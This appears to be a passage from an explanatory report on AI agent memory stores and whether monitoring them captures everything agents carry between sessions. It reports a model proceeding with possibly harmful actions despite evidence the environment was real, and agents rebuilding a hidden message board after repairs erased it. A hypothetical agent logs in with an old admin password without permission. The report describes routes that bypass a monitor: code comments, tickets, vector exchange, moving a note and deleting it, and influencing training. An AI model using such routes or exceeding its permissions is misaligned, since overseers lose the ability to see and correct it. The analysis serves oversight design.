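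Text descriptions of the residual stream also suggested that the model had unspoken doubts. At 44 of the 234 actions where it explicitly called the environment simulated, the descriptions indicated a real one. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such descriptions can contain invented details. The replays were more informative, and showed that stronger signs of a real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to admit that it might cause harm, but no less likely to go ahead. It gave up its original route for uploading the package only when a tool result stated outright that the server was on the public internet.

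## Memory stores as the only link between sessions

The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed on what they had learned by leaving text in a package service, where agents in other runs could read it. The memory store is an agent's official place for such text. The case for monitoring it is that a model with fixed weights starts every session in the same state and loses what it learned in earlier sessions unless something brings it back, so a plan that runs over several sessions would have to pass through the store.

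To see what this argument assumes, one can list everything that determines what a model writes in a session:

Y = M(W, S, U, R, z).

Y is the output, W the weights, S what the program loads from the memory store, U what users write, R what tools return, and z a fresh random seed. An earlier session can affect Y only by affecting one of the others. The store is therefore the only link if three conditions hold:

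- Nobody updates the weights between the two sessions.
- The program clears the key-value cache and any other internal state.
- Nothing else that the earlier session wrote or changed reaches the later one through users or tools.

A company that runs its own model can check the first two. The third fails for most useful agents, because people use them to change things that last. A coding agent that writes a program on Monday and opens it again on Tuesday has two memory stores, its notes and the program.

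The argument also applies only to information that the model can't work out again. A model that would leave out a security check whenever it had the chance would do so without a stored reminder, because every session uses the same weights. For example, after OpenAI's repairs erased the agents' message board, agents soon built another. They may have found traces of the first board or had the same idea again.

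### Notes, databases and summaries

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with an empty context and then loads text files. People write some of these files, such as instructions for testing the program. The model writes others, which hold notes about the user, the user's corrections, the state of the project, and where to find outside information such as an issue tracker. Every session loads an index of these notes, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. The model opens the detailed notes when it needs them.

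Anthropic designed these notes to leave out anything the model can find in the code. This saves space, but a monitor that reads only the notes misses part of what the agent carries forward, even when the agent works as intended.

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool for developers who build their own agents. With it, the model checks a directory of files before starting a task. The model can view, create, edit, rename and delete files there, but only through requests that the developer's application carries out. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a list of features to build, and that each later session start by reading both and update the log before it ends.

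In other products, a separate process writes the memories. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the coding agent Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then turns it into memory files in the background. Operators can choose one model to extract memories from each conversation and another to merge them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a similar process in ChatGPT, which combines information from many chats and revises the result over time.

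A retrieval database can hold more memories than would fit in a prompt. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* returns either all stored memories or those most similar to the current conversation. It measures similarity using embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. The vectors are only used to select memories, which enter the prompt as text. But the selection also carries information. A choice of five memories out of 1,000 can convey up to 43 bits, so a monitor needs a record of what each session loaded as well as a copy of the database.

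Programs also have to shorten conversations that would otherwise outgrow the model's context window, a process developers call compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a method in which Claude writes a summary that replaces the older part of the conversation. The summary then serves as a memory store for that part, even though the session hasn't ended.

Anthropic's summaries are text, while the corresponding item from OpenAI is encrypted and described by the company as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to OpenAI documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's messages stay as they were, while the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning all go into the encrypted item. A developer who builds on OpenAI's models therefore knows where this information passes but can't read it there. The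 Agent Client Protocol, a shared format for connecting agents to other software, has a draft field for a readable copy of a summary. Anyone who monitors the copy has to trust that it matches what the model receives.

### Why rewritten vectors remove the bound

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, readable memory adds nothing to opaque serial depth, the length of the longest stretch of computation between readable points. An agent with a notes file has to put its conclusions into words before the next session can build on them. Even if it worked on a project for a year, the depth would still be that of one forward pass, which is 5,160 for the 60-layer model in the earlier examples.

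Suppose the agent instead stores a vector from its top layer and feeds it into the bottom layer in the next session:

1. The first session computes a vector from text, in up to 5,160 steps, and stores it.
2. The second session reads the vector, processes it and stores a new one. The chain now has up to 10,320 steps.
3. If every session does this once, the chain has up to 5,160 · n steps after n sessions.

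After 1,000 sessions, the total is about 5.2 million steps, the same number that latent feedback allows over 1,000 tokens. Latent feedback has to stop when the text reaches the model's maximum length, but an agent can have any number of sessions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the number of layers, the number of tokens and the width of the vectors no longer limit the depth. One could still calculate a limit from the number of writes to memory, but they expect it to be too high to reassure anyone.

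Stored vectors are much less of a problem if nothing rewrites them. If the system computes each vector directly from text, the longest chain is two forward passes, one to produce the vector and one to use it, or 10,320 steps. A saved key-value cache adds even less. Each layer still builds only on the layers below it, so the depth is about the same as if the two sessions were one long text. However, a saved cache can outlast the text it came from, and a monitor would then have only the cache, which is unreadable.

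*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* reaches the same result, in which the longest chain of unreadable memories sets the depth. Sheffield and colleagues find such memories somewhat less concerning than a model that reasons in vectors from token to token, because the loop between sessions is slower.

Encryption by itself doesn't change the depth. If OpenAI's compaction item contains text, the depth is the same as with an ordinary summary, even though outsiders can't read the item. If the item contains vectors that the model processes and turns into the next item, the depth grows with each compaction.

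*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), an AISI report based on interviews with 25 experts, lists memory as one of five sources of evidence for people who oversee AI systems. Taylor writes in a summary that current systems store memories and communicate with one another in text, which helps oversight, but that future systems might use vectors or keep changing their weights between sessions.

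### Learning in the weights

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish systems that learn by adding to a memory from systems whose parameters change after release. In the second kind, the parameters W differ from one session to the next, so the notes file is not the only link between sessions, even if it is the only file the agent can write to.

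The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, gives the example of a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, nobody has evaluated its current weights. Lawfare reported that the company Cursor was already updating its Tab coding model several times a day, but that no lab had released a general-purpose model that learns from everyday use by updating itself.

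Whether such learning adds to opaque serial depth depends on when it happens. Sheffield and colleagues do count test-time training, in which the weights change many times while the model works on a single task. In the simplest version, the system adjusts the weights so that the model would have been slightly better at predicting the text it has just read. The adjustment starts from the model's output and reaches every layer, so a result from the last layer can affect the first layer at a later token without appearing in the text.

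They worry more about a variant in which developers also train the model to make these updates as useful as possible for its later work. That training directly rewards the model for storing unreadable results in its weights.

The definition of opaque serial depth excludes training between sessions, on the view that training is a separate process that a company runs on the model. A model retrained every night on the day's transcripts could therefore have the same opaque serial depth as one that never changes. But information from Monday's session could reach Tuesday's through the weights, and the depth figure would not reflect this.

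### Agents that exchange vectors

A chain of unreadable computation can also run through several agents without a memory store. Suppose three agents pass a vector around in a circle, and each puts it through 60 layers before passing it on. After 100 turns, the chain could have 516,000 steps. If the agents exchanged written messages instead, it would have at most 5,160 steps.

Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not track one worrying change. Some future agents might reason at length in vectors but still write to one another in text. If they switched to exchanging vectors, a monitor would lose the text messages, which may be the most readable record of what the agents are doing together.

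### One password, three sessions

Consider a coding agent that maintains a shop's website. In the first session, while repairing the login page, it discovers that an old administrator password still works. In the second session, it changes a date format. In the third, it needs to change the payment settings, has no permission to do so, and logs in with the old password. The password could have reached the third session by any of these routes:

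| Route | What happens in or after the first session | How it reaches the third session | Visible in the notes file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | The agent writes down the password | The program loads the notes | Yes |
| Code comment | The agent leaves a comment beside the login code | The agent opens that file | No |
| Ticket | The agent reports the password in the issue tracker | The agent searches the tracker | No |
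| Another agent | The agent tells the agent that publishes the site | That agent answers a question from its own notes | No |
| Person | The agent mentions the password in its reply | The user repeats it in the new request | No |
| Training | The developer trains the model on the transcript | The new weights contain it | No |

Monitoring the notes file covers one of the six routes. The agent can use the other five without hiding anything. For example, reporting an old password in a ticket is good practice. The notes might also contain only a pointer, such as "for login problems, see ticket 418". The monitor would have no reason to flag that line, and somebody could change the ticket after the monitor had checked it.

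The second session makes indirect routes possible. The agent could write the password in its notes in the first session, then copy it into a code comment and delete the note in the second. A monitor that checks the notes just before the third session would find the deleted line only if it had kept earlier versions.

The notes, the comment, the ticket, the other agent's answer and the user's message all enter the third session's transcript as text, so a monitor that reads everything the model receives covers every route except training. But it reads them only once the session is under way. The transcript may also not show who wrote the comment or why, and the login may look like any other.

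A monitor that also has the first transcript can see where the password came from and that nobody authorised the agent to use it. Earlier transcripts also matter in Adam and colleagues' example, where an agent copied an access key into a project and later published the project. If those two steps fall in different sessions, each request looks harmless to a monitor that gets one session at a time. A monitor can compare sessions only while the operator keeps the transcripts. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a note can outlast the record of how the agent came to write it. Codex stores supporting evidence from earlier conversations with its memories, so a monitor can check the memories against that evidence.

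### Training on the transcripts

The last route in the table also exists in ordinary products. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user switches this off. A password that appears in one transcript may well leave no trace in the weights, but a habit that appears in thousands is more likely to leave one. Deleting the memories or chats after training doesn't remove it from the model. Developers can best inspect this route before training, while the information is still text.

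In principle, a model might also deliberately influence later versions without writing anything to a memory store, by showing during training the behavior it aims to pass on to them.

### What memories leave out or change

A memory is usually much shorter than the conversation it came from, so it leaves out information. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT could recall and correctly use facts about a user from earlier chats. It succeeded 41.5% of the time with the 2024 memory system, 67.9% with the 2025 version and 82.8% with the 2026 version. When it failed, the system may not have stored the fact, may not have retrieved it, or may have retrieved it without using it.

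Updating a memory can also make it false. In one of OpenAI's examples, the background process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to a statement that the user went there. If the user had cancelled the trip without mentioning it, the new memory would be wrong, and its wording would not show that the process had inferred it from the date.

Compaction can remove instructions that matter for safety. Anthropic notes that Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file after compaction, but instructions given only in conversation may be lost. If the shop's owner told the agent in conversation not to touch the payment settings and the summary left that out, the agent might later change them. A monitor with only the summary would have no record of the instruction.

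Repeated summaries can make these losses worse. If the model rewrites its whole summary each time and has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, the chance that the detail survives ten rewrites is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). *Compaction*, part of UK AISI's guide to its evaluation software, describes a method in which each new summary covers only the text since the last one. This avoids rewriting old details, but anything the first summary omitted stays out.

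Users who review the memories a system keeps about them may see even less. ChatGPT shows a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI says the summary may omit details and the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped the reply. Saved memories and chats are separate records, so deleting a chat can leave a memory of it, and deleting a memory leaves the chat, which ChatGPT may be able to consult again.

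### Checking a memory before its next use

Despite these gaps, a memory store is much easier to inspect than the other choke points. Claude Code loads 25 kilobytes from its index, while a monitor recording one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 over 10,000 tokens would have to store more than 3,000 times as much. The notes also sit unused between sessions, so a person could spend an hour reading them and still keep the next session from loading them, whereas a monitor of the chain of thought may have seconds to respond.

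This delay helps against memory poisoning, in which false information gets into the store and the agent acts on it in later sessions. Google Cloud recommends screening the text that goes into its store. OpenAI lets operators stop Codex from creating memories from conversations that used web search or certain outside tools. This blocks one route for an attacker but also loses any useful information from those conversations.

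An operator can test whether a suspicious line in an agent's notes affects its behavior by running the next task many times with the line and many times without it, then comparing the agent's actions. This works even if nobody understands why the line has an effect. However, the comparison shows no difference if the agent would behave the same way without the line.

These checks are reliable only if the agent can't change the monitor's copy. With Anthropic's memory tool, the developer's application carries out every write and can save each version where the agent can't reach it. Claude Code and Codex keep their memories in ordinary files on the user's computer by default, so other software may be able to change them. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the guide to a Codex feature that builds memories from screen captures, warns that other programs on the computer can access those files. Claude Code can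 log which instruction files each session loads and why, which helps a monitor find sources it wasn't watching.

How close the memory store comes to being the only link between sessions depends on the agent's job. If an agent answers customers' questions, can write only to its memory store, and runs on a model that is not retrained, the only other way for information to pass between sessions is through the customers. An operator could put a coding agent in a similar position by giving it a fresh copy of the original project each session, but the agent would then have to start its work over each time.
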